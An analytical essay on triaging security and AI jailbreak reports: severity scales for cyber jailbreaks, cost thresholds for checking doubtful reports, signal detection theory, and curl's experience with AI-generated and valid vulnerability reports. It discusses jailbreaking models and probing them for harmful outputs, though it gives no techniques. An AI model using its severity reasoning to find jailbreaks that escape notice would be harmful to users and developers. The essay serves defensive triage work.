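People often disagree about how harmful a finding is even when they agree on what the model did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but contest their severity, although FAR.AI tests models for many of those developers before release. In software security, people can at least argue about severity using a shared system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. There was no equivalent for jailbreaks in June 2026, when the government and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about the same report.

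In July, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it had worked with industry partners. It covers only jailbreaks related to hacking and grades them on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. Output that speeds up experts scores higher than output that helps only novices. If many of the results are wrong and an expert has to pick out the good ones, the score falls.
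- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score zero.

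The scores add up to an initial level of 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

If a jailbreak adds no capability, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad, easy and well known it is. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the finding would score at or near zero for capability gain, and it might make no difference that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy. The government, however, had treated the same finding as a threat to national security.

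Reviewers may raise the initial level but not lower it, so the rule favours overrating a jailbreak over underrating it. They might raise the level because one output is dangerous enough by itself, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other unfixed ones. It isn't clear from the draft whether reviewers could also raise a jailbreak that the zero rule has put at level 0.

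Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the widely used logging software Log4j. Attackers made nearly a million attempts to exploit it within 72 hours of its disclosure in December 2021, according to figures from Check Point Research in ITPro's *Log4Shell*. Anthropic asks readers to imagine a jailbroken model that finds the vulnerability that month, when no other tool or model can. That jailbreak would be severe. A jailbreak that leads a model to find the same vulnerability today is level 0, because every scanner already detects it. Since severity depends on what attackers can get elsewhere, a jailbreak could lose its severity between the report and the triage if another company released a capable model.

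### Why researchers can seldom work out the score themselves

To score capability gain, a researcher would have to know what every widely available tool and model can do, and know enough about hacking to judge whether the output would help an expert. For the Amazon report, Anthropic checked what other models could do by running the tasks on at least eight of them, and it had two weeks and help from the government and Amazon. Few people who happen to find a jailbreak have both the access to run such tests and the expertise to judge the output.

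Scoring a flaw's breadth and ease of weaponization requires a researcher to request many kinds of harmful output and check how close each comes to a working attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, and that safe harbours may not clearly cover it. A careful researcher might therefore reasonably stop after one worrying reply, when she still knows very little about how broad the flaw is or how easily it could be weaponized.

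Discoverability depends on what other people know. A researcher can say that she has told nobody about a jailbreak, but not whether someone else has already found it and kept quiet. Only the developer is likely to know whether a fix is likely soon and which other jailbreaks remain unfixed. So even if the researcher managed to score all four axes correctly, she could not predict the final level.

The industry has since moved towards a common version of the scale. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released the first version of a framework for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to the scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The framework has four similar factors, according to Kumari: capability gain, the scope of the capability, ease of deployment and ease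 of discovery. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December. A shared standard should help developers and governments argue about the same thing, but a researcher would still have to determine what a jailbreak adds to existing tools.

Some scores are much easier for outsiders to calculate. 0DIN, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, publishes its formula and a page where researchers can test their results. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores each jailbreak from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors it affects, how flexibly it works across subjects and how dangerous the output is. A researcher can work out most of this from her own tests, because the listed criteria don't compare the output with what is already available. A jailbreak that got a model to reproduce a well-known hacking manual could therefore score well with 0DIN and zero on Anthropic's scale.

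## When is a doubtful report worth checking?

A programme should check a doubtful report when the loss that the check would prevent, on average, is larger than the cost of the check. Let c be the cost of the check, L the loss that a real issue would cause if nobody caught it in time, and q the chance that nobody else would. If the report has probability p of being real, checking it prevents an average loss of p × q × L. So checking pays when

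p > c / (q × L)

Suppose a check takes an engineer two hours and costs $200. A real issue would cost $20,000, and there is an even chance that someone else would catch it in time, so q × L is $10,000. The threshold is then $200 / $10,000, or 2 per cent. The dollar figures here and below are illustrative.

Three of the hundred hypothetical researchers who each saw a stranger's invoice had found a real leak. That rate of 3 per cent puts their reports just above the threshold for checking. Checking all hundred would cost the programme $20,000 and prevent $30,000 of losses.

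### Checks that make mistakes

That calculation assumes that checks always identify real issues. If checks identify only half of the real issues, they prevent half as much loss for the same money, and the threshold doubles to 4 per cent. Checking the hundred invoice reports would then cost $20,000 and prevent $15,000 of losses, so it would no longer be worthwhile.

A weak check can still be worthwhile if it is cheap. If a flaw appears in 5 per cent of attempts, rerunning the prompt ten times has only a 40 per cent chance of finding it. But if those reruns cost $20, they are worth doing when the probability that the flaw exists is as low as 0.5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a thorough $200 check. Failing to find the flaw this way is only weak evidence against it, though. Ten ordinary replies would lower its probability from 3 per cent to about 1.8 per cent, which is so close to the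 2 per cent threshold that a small error in any of the figures could change whether the thorough check is worth running.

Checks can also confirm problems that aren't there. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security alerts, experienced human analysts recognise about 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. Suppose a $200 check performs in the middle of both ranges, and each false alarm it confirms leads to $1,000 of needless repairs. The threshold then rises from 2 to 5 per cent. Most of the rise comes from the needless repairs, as missed attacks alone would raise it only to about 2.3 per cent.

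Checking also stops being worthwhile once a report is likely enough to be real. Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, a doctor should withhold treatment; above the upper one, she should treat without testing; in between, she should test. Similarly, if a precautionary fix costs $1,000 and a perfect check costs $200, a developer should skip the check once a report is more than 80 per cent likely to be real, because the average cost of fixing something that wasn't broken is then less than $200.

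### Signal detection theory

The threshold formula takes the probability p as given. Signal detection theory explains how to get from a piece of evidence to a decision. *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022) traces the theory to wartime radar and applies it to aviation security.

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, considered an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it is only noise or contains a signal. The best method is to calculate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed voltage would be with a signal than without one, and decide that there is a signal if the ratio exceeds a cut-off.

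For reports, the "signal" is a real issue and the evidence is everything the triager can see, such as screenshots, timestamps and failed attempts to reproduce the problem. The triager should check a report when

likelihood ratio > (share of reports that are false ÷ share that are real) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed issue)

In the running example, a false alarm costs $200 and a missed issue costs $9,800, which is the $10,000 loss a check would have prevented minus the $200 the check would have cost. The rule based on these costs is the same as before, but it now separates the evidence in one report from the base rate, which is the share of all incoming reports that are real.

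| Share of incoming reports that are real | Likelihood ratio a report needs |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.39 |
| 2% | 1 |
| 0.5% | 4.1 |

If 5 per cent of reports are real, staff should check even a report whose details point somewhat towards a false alarm. If only 0.5 per cent are real, the details must be about four times as common in reports of real issues as in false alarms. An exact timestamp, for example, might be three times as common in reports of real leaks, which wouldn't be enough on its own.

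The base rate of correct reports can change quickly. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, described such a change in a comment that Willison quoted in April 2026. Two years earlier, the team had received two or three reports a week. Worthless AI-written reports then raised that to about ten a week. By early 2026 the team was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. A cut-off that suited the team in 2025 would have rejected far too many reports a few months later.

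People also adjust their cut-offs to what they stand to gain or lose. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied the theory to people trying to see a faint light against a uniform background. In experiments for a companion paper, *The human use of information*, observers tended towards the behaviour that maximised their expected gain. If triagers behave similarly, a manager who counts their fruitless checks but never hears about missed issues is encouraging them to be too strict.

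Moving the cut-off always reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but better evidence can reduce both. The next table shows this for 1,000 reports, 50 of them real. It uses a standard model in which a triager gives each report a score, and the scores of real and false reports form two overlapping bell curves of the same width. The centres of the curves are one standard deviation apart with weak evidence and two with better evidence.

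| Cut-off | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 8 missed issues, 475 false alarms | 1 missed issue, 475 false alarms |
| Middle | 15 missed issues, 293 false alarms | 3 missed issues, 293 false alarms |
| Strict | 25 missed issues, 151 false alarms | 8 missed issues, 151 false alarms |

A programme that uses the middle cut-off with weak evidence misses 15 issues and has 293 false alarms. If it gets better evidence and moves to the strict cut-off, both numbers fall by roughly half. Given how the example weighs missed issues against false alarms, the lenient cut-off is the best of the three when the evidence is weak, and the middle one is best when the evidence is better. So a programme with poor evidence has more reason to be lenient, provided it has time for the checks.

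Requiring a proof of concept is one way to get better evidence, but it can exclude many real issues. Ni, Sabino and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis*, studied 1,883 reports from a tool that looks for ways to inject malicious commands or code into JavaScript packages. The tool also tries to build a working attack for each report, and succeeded for 644. Two of the researchers examined the other 1,239 by hand and judged 606 to be exploitable. Accepting only the reports with an automatically built attack would have removed all 633 false alarms, but also almost half of the 1,250 real vulnerabilities. A programme that takes reports from people might lose fewer under the same rule, because a skilled person could have built some of the missing attacks.

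### More reports than staff can check

Suppose a programme receives 100 reports a week, 5 of them real, and its staff have 40 hours for checks that take 2 hours each. Checking every report would take 200 hours, yet every report qualifies under the simple rule, because its 5 per cent chance of being real is well above the 2 per cent threshold. If staff pick 20 reports at random, they find one real issue a week on average.

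If the programme raises its bar and receives 30 reports, 4 of them real, staff can check two thirds of the reports and find about 2.7 real issues. The higher bar excludes one real report, but staff catch nearly three times as many issues as they would with the lower bar.

The simple rule fails because it treats $200 as the full cost of a check. When staff have no spare hours, a check also uses time they could have spent on another report. An average check in the stricter programme prevents $1,333 of losses, while checking a report with a 5 per cent chance of being real prevents $500 on average. Spending two hours on the doubtful report instead therefore costs the programme $833, whatever it pays its engineers. With fixed hours, staff should start with the reports where a check is expected to prevent the most losses per hour, and stop when time runs out.

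The simple rule is still useful for deciding whether to hire. If an extra check costs $200 and prevents an average loss of $500, the programme should pay for more checks. Tarreau says the kernel team brought in more maintainers to handle the large number of correct reports it received. But a programme can't always find people with the right knowledge, and it can't find them within a few days.

A quick screen can make better use of the existing staff. Suppose someone spends five minutes on each of the 100 reports, keeping 4 of the 5 real ones and a tenth of the false ones. The screen takes a little over eight hours and leaves 13 or 14 reports, which take about 27 hours to check in full.

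| Approach | Reports received | Real reports received | Staff hours | Real issues found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bar, random checks | 100 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Higher bar, random checks | 30 | 4 | 40 | 2.7 |
| Low bar, five-minute screen, full checks | 100 | 5 | about 35 | 4 |

This result depends heavily on how many false alarms the screen removes. If it let through a quarter of them instead of a tenth, 28 reports would reach the second stage. Staff would have time after screening to check only 16 of those, and would find about 2.3 real issues, fewer than under the higher bar. The screen has to remove about four fifths of the false alarms to do better than the higher bar.

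That is a demanding standard for five minutes' work. The analysts in *SIR-Bench* let through 20 to 30 per cent of false alarms, and nothing suggests that they were limited to five minutes. Judging a report by reading it has also become harder. The 2026 survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* notes that a well-written report used to suggest careful analysis, but that inexperienced people can now generate reports that follow all the conventions. In signal detection terms, the likelihood ratio of good writing has moved closer to 1.

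Software can screen much faster. Ni and colleagues trained a language model to rank the reports that their tool had failed to confirm. In a test on 119 such reports, staff following the ranking would have needed 74 inspections to find 90 per cent of the exploitable ones, compared with about 107 in random order. The model also let through a quarter of the false alarms, but it took only a fraction of a second per report. If a model did as well in the 100-report week, staff could spend all 40 hours on full checks and would find about 3.2 real issues.

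Such a model might do much worse on an ordinary inbox. The test reports all came from one tool, in one format, and described two related kinds of flaw. More than half were real. In a simulation with four false reports for every real one, the model's precision (the share of flagged reports that were real) fell from 90 per cent to about 46 per cent. The model was just as good at telling real reports from false ones, but it wrongly flagged more reports because many more were false.

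The table also overstates the low bar's advantage, because a stricter programme could use a screen too. If the same screen worked equally well on its 30 reports, staff would find 3.2 real issues in about 14 hours. They could spend the other 26 hours checking some of the reports the screen rejected, which would raise the total to about 3.6. The low bar would then find only about 0.4 more real issues a week. The true advantage is probably somewhat larger, because false reports that get past a high bar are likely to look more convincing and so pass the screen more often.

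*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reaches a related result with a model in which companies, researchers and attackers race to find the same vulnerabilities. Stricter participation rules deter some researchers but not attackers, who never use the bounty platform, so the company suffers more breaches but has fewer reports to process. In the paper's main calculation, the stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If processing reports costs nothing, this raises the company's total cost from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's arbitrary units. As processing gets more expensive, the extra cost shrinks and eventually becomes a saving.

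The point at which stricter rules become worthwhile rises with the cost of a breach. This fits the simple formula, in which a larger L also favours leniency. However, the result applies only to a company that leaves its bounties unchanged. A company that keeps adjusting them never gains from stricter rules at the values used in the model, because it can reduce the number of reports by paying less. The model also assumes that reports increase with expert researchers' effort, and it leaves out the surge of AI-written reports that led platforms to tighten their rules. It may therefore understate how much a company would save by discouraging worthless reports.

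The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that reporters who are unsure whether a bug is a security issue should report it privately, because the security team "would rather triage a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability". It also warns that ordinary bugs use up triage capacity that other reports need. However, the team insists on a way to reproduce every bug, reasoning that nobody can exploit a bug that nobody can reproduce. That reasoning doesn't carry over well to language models, since an attacker can keep trying a prompt that works once in a hundred attempts.

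### Losses that are hard to estimate

The threshold is inversely proportional to L. If a programme's estimate of $10,000 for q × L could be ten times too high or too low, the true threshold could be anywhere from 0.2 to 20 per cent. A report that is 40 per cent likely to be real is worth checking anywhere in that range, but for most doubtful reports the answer depends on the estimate.

Past experience is a poor guide when rare disasters account for most of the loss. Suppose one real flaw in a thousand leads to a loss of $10 million and the rest do no harm. The average loss is $10,000, but a programme that has handled 300 real flaws has a 74 per cent chance of having had no such loss. Anyone relying on its records would then estimate the average loss at zero. Experts may disagree about L even for a report they have all studied, as the US government and Anthropic did in June 2026.

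Uncertainty about L does not by itself justify ignoring a report. If a loss is equally likely to be $1,000 or $100,000, the average is $50,500, and a $200 check is worth its cost at any probability above about 0.4 per cent (taking q as 1). A programme that used the smaller figure because it seemed more realistic would set the threshold at 20 per cent.

But by this formula, almost any report is worth checking if the possible loss is large enough. If a real issue could cause $10 billion of harm and nobody else would catch it, a $200 check breaks even when the report has a one in fifty million chance of being right. Nearly any email that mentions a biological weapon would meet that bar. Reporters could also get attention by claiming bigger disasters, and some already exaggerate. According to the kernel's rules, many AI-written reports go to great lengths to invent theoretical consequences, and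 reporters should keep to verifiable facts.

L should be the average loss from a real issue of the kind described, and part of the problem comes from using the worst imaginable loss instead. If a real jailbreak has a one in a million chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster, that possibility adds $10,000 to L. A triager should also become more sceptical as the claimed harm grows, unless the evidence grows with it, because a larger claim takes no more effort to write.

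The formula gives little practical help when even a careful estimate combines a tiny probability with enormous consequences. It is more useful to consider how reports compete for limited time. If every report in the queue claims the same catastrophe, L is the same for all of them, and the ranking depends on which are most likely to be real and quickest to check. If only one does, the programme can easily spare five minutes to look at it. The decision is harder when a report still seems very unlikely after the quick look and would take weeks to rule out. Those weeks could go to other reports that also have a small chance of preventing a disaster, so a large L is not enough reason to choose this one.

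### Duplicates and related reports

The formula treats each report separately, but reports often concern the same or similar flaws. According to TechRadar's *Almost entirely unmanageable*, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security list because people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Once staff have confirmed a flaw, checking another report of it prevents no further loss, however likely that report is to be real.

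Duplicates also change the odds in the 100-report week. If the five real reports describe five different flaws, 20 random checks have a 20 per cent chance of finding each one. If all five describe the same flaw, the chance of finding it rises to 68 per cent. When forty people report the same harmless behaviour, one check can settle all forty reports, provided someone recognises that they describe the same thing.

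Several reports of the same problem are stronger evidence when the reporters found it independently. If two customers separately report seeing the same stranger's invoice, that is strong evidence of a leak. Matching reports from two people who ran the same AI tool on the same code are much weaker evidence, because the tool could have made the same mistake twice.

Reports of different flaws can be related too. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, found that almost half of the advisories published in 2026 concerned a kind of vulnerability that developers had already patched in the same package, compared with at most 10 per cent in every year up to 2024. For AI agents and tools, the typical gap between the two advisories was 11 days. Staff who have just confirmed one flaw should therefore consider similar reports about the same product more likely to be true.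 Checking the first report is worth more than the formula implies, because the result also helps them judge the others.

Rediscovery also affects q, the chance that nobody else would catch the issue in time. Under the kernel's rules, reporters should treat any bug they found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs simultaneously, often on the same day. If so, turning away one of those reports may do little harm. But other people's tools do not find everything. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models could rediscover vulnerabilities that AI systems had already found. Most could be rediscovered, but no single run found them all. Four runs found 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities per model than one run, and mixing models helped further. In the smaller *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found two of six target bugs and Claude Opus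 4.7 found one. Both benchmarks specified which files to examine, so finding the bugs from scratch would be harder.

The second person to find a flaw may be an attacker. A participant in a mailing-list discussion archived by Openwall (2026) pointed out that a well-meaning second finder sends a duplicate report, whereas a malicious one exploits the flaw while the developer is still keeping it secret. When another participant suggested using duplicates to set priorities, the reply was that duplicates may show that a bug is easy to find and so "already quasi-public". If a flaw is easy to rediscover, someone else is more likely to report it, but there is also less time to act on the first report. Easy rediscovery reduces q only if the other report is likely to arrive before an attack.

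Nobody can rediscover the invoice fault by running a scanning tool, as anyone can with a bug in public code. Other customers who see a stranger's data will find it just as hard to prove, and a programme that demands a repeatable demonstration will turn them all away. It therefore can't count on another customer to report the fault. This bar pushes q towards 1, which lowers the probability at which a check would have been worthwhile.

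## What do false alarms cost?

The fullest public record comes from curl, a free tool and code library for moving data over the internet, with about thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, publishes figures on the security reports it receives and writes frankly about reading them.

### The end of curl's bounty

Curl opened its bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019, and a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, credits curl's program with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which researchers earned over $100,000.

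In earlier years, a little over 15 per cent of the reports curl received described real vulnerabilities. In 2025, the rate fell below 5 per cent. One cause was AI slop, meaning reports of vulnerabilities that a chatbot had made up. But according to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, slop accounted for only about a fifth of the reports in the first half of 2025, and genuine vulnerabilities for about a twentieth. The rest were people's own mistakes, bugs that didn't affect security, and reports that the team suspected an AI had written but couldn't be sure about. Stenberg also felt that reporters had become more argumentative. Some went to great lengths to present their findings as critical but rarely helped to fix them.

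The number of reports was also rising. The team received 520 in the six years to April 2025, or about 1.7 a week, according to *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, which Stenberg posted under his username, bagder. His weekly email of 26 September 2025 put the total at 600, or between three and four a week since April. Twenty more arrived in the first sixteen days of 2026, seven of them within sixteen hours. Stenberg wrote on 16 January 2026 that some of those seven described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability.

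The curl project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026, hoping that fewer people would make up reports if they couldn't earn money from them.

### What each real finding cost

Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that three or four of the seven people on curl's security team look at each report, and that each of them spends between half an hour and three hours on it. A report therefore takes 1.5 to 12 hours of work. If 15 per cent of reports are valid, the team checks about seven for each real vulnerability, which takes 10 to 80 hours. If 5 per cent are valid, it checks twenty, which takes 30 to 240 hours. The true figures are probably nearer the low end of each range, since few reports would take four people three hours each.

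This time was worth more than the rewards. At the earlier example's rate of $100 an hour, the team spent at least $3,000 worth of time per real vulnerability in 2025, while the average reward over the life of the bounty was about $1,150. The team supplied the time, but the fund paid the rewards, and only for confirmed vulnerabilities. The fall in the validity rate therefore tripled the team's work per real vulnerability but did not raise what the fund paid for each one.

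At the 5 per cent rate, and with checks of 1.5 hours, checking every report is worthwhile if the average real vulnerability would otherwise do more than $3,000 of harm. That is easy to believe of curl, which has thirty billion installations, even though nearly all of its recent vulnerabilities have been minor. But the benefit goes to curl's users, while the maintainers give up the time. Stenberg works on curl full time and can absorb a wasted afternoon. His colleagues on the security team might have only three hours a week for the project, and one long report can use up all of that. Eight reports came in during the week before Stenberg wrote about this.

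### After the payments ended

Curl received fewer reports in February 2026, but ending payments may not fully explain the drop. Curl had also moved its reporting channel from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code, at the same time, and some people may not have found the new form. In his weekly email of 12 February, Stenberg thought it was too early to judge. Some slop had already reached the new inbox.

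The move to GitHub went badly. GitHub emailed the full text of private reports, gave the team nowhere to discuss them without the reporter, and offered no way to publish invalid reports or label them as slop. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

Reports then arrived faster than ever. By mid-April the team was getting one every twenty hours on average, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 April 2026. On 14 May it received eighteen in 24 hours, which would have been two months' worth two years earlier, as he noted in his email of 18 May. Even at 1.5 hours each, those eighteen reports would take 27 hours to check.

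The reports had also become much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 to 16 per cent of them were valid and that slop was no longer a problem.

| Period | Reports a week | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Reports checked per confirmed vulnerability | Unconfirmed reports a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to April 2025 | 1.7 | 15% | 7 | 1.4 |
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 5% | 20 | 1.9 |
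| April 2026 | 8.4 | 15–16% | 6 or 7 | 7.1 |

Although the validity rate tripled, the team had to deal with nearly four times as many unconfirmed reports as in early 2025, because so many more reports arrived. It also learned of about 1.3 real vulnerabilities a week, compared with one every ten weeks. The June release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Stenberg announced that the October release fixed 22, including the first that curl had rated as high severity since 2023.

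So ending payments didn't keep the number of reports down for long. It may have helped to get rid of the slop, which did not return in large amounts when curl went back to HackerOne, but better AI tools are a likelier explanation. People from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, and it is unlikely that all of them had just cancelled a bounty. His poll was informal, and people who had noticed a change were more likely to answer it, but Willy Tarreau saw the same change on the kernel's security list.

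Curl's bad year was less typical, so its 5 per cent is a poor guess at the validity rate of an average programme in 2025. HackerOne gave Stenberg its figures for comparable open-source bounties, such as those of Ruby and Node, and most had received about as many reports as before, or slightly fewer. He suspects that money was a large part of the problem, but the other programmes paid bounties too, and he does not know why curl fared worse. Google's open-source bounty had a similar surge, however, and when Google paused product reports to it in 2026, it turned away any real ones as well.

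### Real bugs, duplicates and inflated severity

Curl's validity rate counts only confirmed vulnerabilities, so a report of a real but harmless bug lowers it as much as a report of a made-up one. Separating these two kinds of report makes a large difference.

| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Real bugs, but not vulnerabilities | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 reports, April 2019 to April 2025 | 78 (15%) | 104 (20%) | 338 (65%) |
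| Reports in 2026, before November | about 15% | about 43% | about 42% |
| 5 claims from a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, May 2026 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 45 claims from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

The second row is rough, because it combines percentages Stenberg gave at different times, and "everything else" can include duplicates as well as false alarms. Still, the share of reports that pointed to something worth fixing seems to have risen from about a third to more than half.

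In October 2026, curl signed up for OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The first email listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg recounts that the curl team confirmed five, a rate not far above the worst of 2025, but that only four of the 45 were false alarms. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the team might have confirmed more a year earlier.

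One of the four false alarms had the problem backwards, and applying its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team spent several hours on the five claims that the Mythos scan's report had labelled "confirmed". Three of them were limitations that curl's documentation already described.

Experts' reports to curl also have a low validity rate. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in June 2026 and reported 22 issues. By 12 June, when Stenberg wrote his weekly email, the team had accepted one of them as a vulnerability. Finding a bug is easier than knowing whether an attacker could use it, and Stenberg thinks both AI tools and people are bad at judging this.

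Reports of ordinary bugs take up time. When Stenberg described the scanner's findings, the team still had eleven to fix, and he notes that AI tools tend to find bugs no user has run into. But a programme that records such reports as false alarms will overstate how much effort it is wasting.

Duplicate reports, which Linus Torvalds complained about on the kernel's list, also waste time, but unlike false alarms they may describe real and serious flaws. Stenberg now sees duplicates so detailed that he doubts people could have written them unaided. Someone still has to read far enough to recognise the flaw, and AI-written reports to curl commonly run to hundreds of lines. A programme can reduce this work by publishing or fixing flaws quickly, but that doesn't help with false alarms, where there is nothing to fix.

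Reporters also exaggerate severity much more often than they understate it. Stenberg finds that the team can quickly place over 90 per cent of reports below high severity, and he calls it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Correcting an exaggeration can take longer than fixing the bug. In late 2025, a researcher reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address beginning with a dot. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such addresses, so the bug could be exploited only in unlikely circumstances. The team fixed it on 8 December but declined to give it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The researcher appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June, then agreed with curl on 24 June, more than six months after the fix.

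The team could have avoided the argument by granting the CVE, but that would have made work for other people. Whenever curl gets a new CVE, security teams around the world check which version they have and install updates. Granting a CVE for an exaggerated report can therefore cause thousands of small false alarms elsewhere. Stenberg counts this extra work as a reason not to publish a CVE for a problem that will never harm anyone.

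### Slower answers, exhaustion and distrust

Checking reports also takes time from other work. By late May 2026, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them, and he apologised for slow replies in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). Curl then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts, a break Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The maintainers used some of the break to review improvements others had submitted, fill gaps in the documentation and return to parts of the code they had neglected.

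The break was an extreme case of slow answers. Anyone without a contract who found a serious flaw on 1 July had to wait over a month to report it. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) says he would be surprised if attackers had gained much from the break, but admits that nobody knows yet. He also expected a rush of reports in August, with more duplicates than usual, because several people might have found the same flaw while the channel was closed.

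False alarms caused only part of this. By the time of the break, most of the reports described something real, and the maintainers had to write fixes and advisories as well as check claims. Even with no false alarms from May onward, they would still have been very busy.

Good reports can exhaust maintainers too, although false alarms seem to hurt morale more than the time spent on them would suggest. Stenberg described the slop of 2025 as mind-numbing and said that debunking it hampered the team's will to live. A few months later he called the flood of good reports "a better load to suffer under", although it was heavier. His wife worried about his hours for the first time, and he worried about his colleagues. A few days into the July break, all the maintainers felt relieved, but by October they were again close to their limit.

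These are one man's accounts of his own team, and he has an interest in attracting sympathy and paying customers. But he promptly announced that the slop had stopped, even though this undercut his best-known complaint.

Because of the strain, curl began asking researchers on 26 October 2026 to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that more people can help with the work. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the vulnerabilities against curl's users, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid.

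False alarms make people distrust later warnings, and this effect is the hardest to measure. Suppose a report contains a detail that is three times as common in real reports as in false ones. The report has about a 14 per cent chance of being real if 5 per cent of all reports are real, and about a 35 per cent chance if 15 per cent are. A triager who got used to curl's reports in 2025 and didn't notice that they had improved by the spring of 2026 would therefore have underestimated such a report's chance of being real by more than half.

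Late in 2026, some of curl's users were still urging Stenberg to ignore AI-written reports, months after most such reports had become accurate. He refused because ignoring a real vulnerability would leave users exposed, no matter how the reporter had found it.

His team seems to have stayed alert. On 15 September, during the flood, it received a report of one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for years and confirmed it within hours. However, the reporter worked at Anthropic and supplied a complete working demonstration, which made the report easy to believe. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a tired team would treat a vague report from a stranger.

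More worryingly, after OSS Scanner's November email, with its 45 mostly trivial findings, Stenberg wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if later results were no better. His complaint was fair, since checking the findings had taken his team days. But if curl left, it would lose the source of the September report, which came from an early use of the scanner and identified a serious vulnerability, and it would be leaving because of exaggerated claims more than false ones.

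### How far the figures apply to AI developers

These figures all come from software security, so they are an imperfect guide to the false-alarm rate of an AI developer's safety channel. Curl's code is public, so anyone can have an AI tool search it and send in whatever turns up. Outsiders can't do that with the private servers behind a chatbot. But they can produce jailbreak attempts in bulk and could report each one that draws a rude or mildly alarming reply.

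Safety reports can also be harder to check than security reports. Most AI-written reports to curl now include code the team can run to trigger the problem. Rerunning a chatbot prompt settles much less, so a safety team may have to spend longer on a doubtful report or close it unresolved.

A safety team would also need to decide how to count its equivalent of "just a bug" reports. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 worked but gave attackers nothing new. Curl's team might have filed a comparable report as a bug, which would have lowered curl's validity rate. A developer that counted every working jailbreak would have classed it as valid. Two safety channels could therefore receive identical reports and publish very different validity rates.

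The hours spent per report probably apply to AI developers better than the validity rate does, because several people with different knowledge have to review a difficult report in either setting. Volunteer exhaustion applies least, because a large AI developer can pay people to triage reports and can hire more of them. However, its few experts on, say, biological weapons could become as overloaded as curl's maintainers.

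## What does it cost to miss a real issue?

A programme can count false alarms because they take up staff time, but a missed issue usually does the programme no immediate harm and may leave no record. If a triager wrongly closes a report, the mistake comes to light only if the flaw surfaces again, perhaps through an attack or a second report, and someone connects it to the first report.

The known cases are therefore a biased sample. Most involve researchers who were sure enough of their findings, and annoyed enough, to go public. Someone with a single screenshot and some doubts is more likely to give up, and if she was right, nobody will find out.

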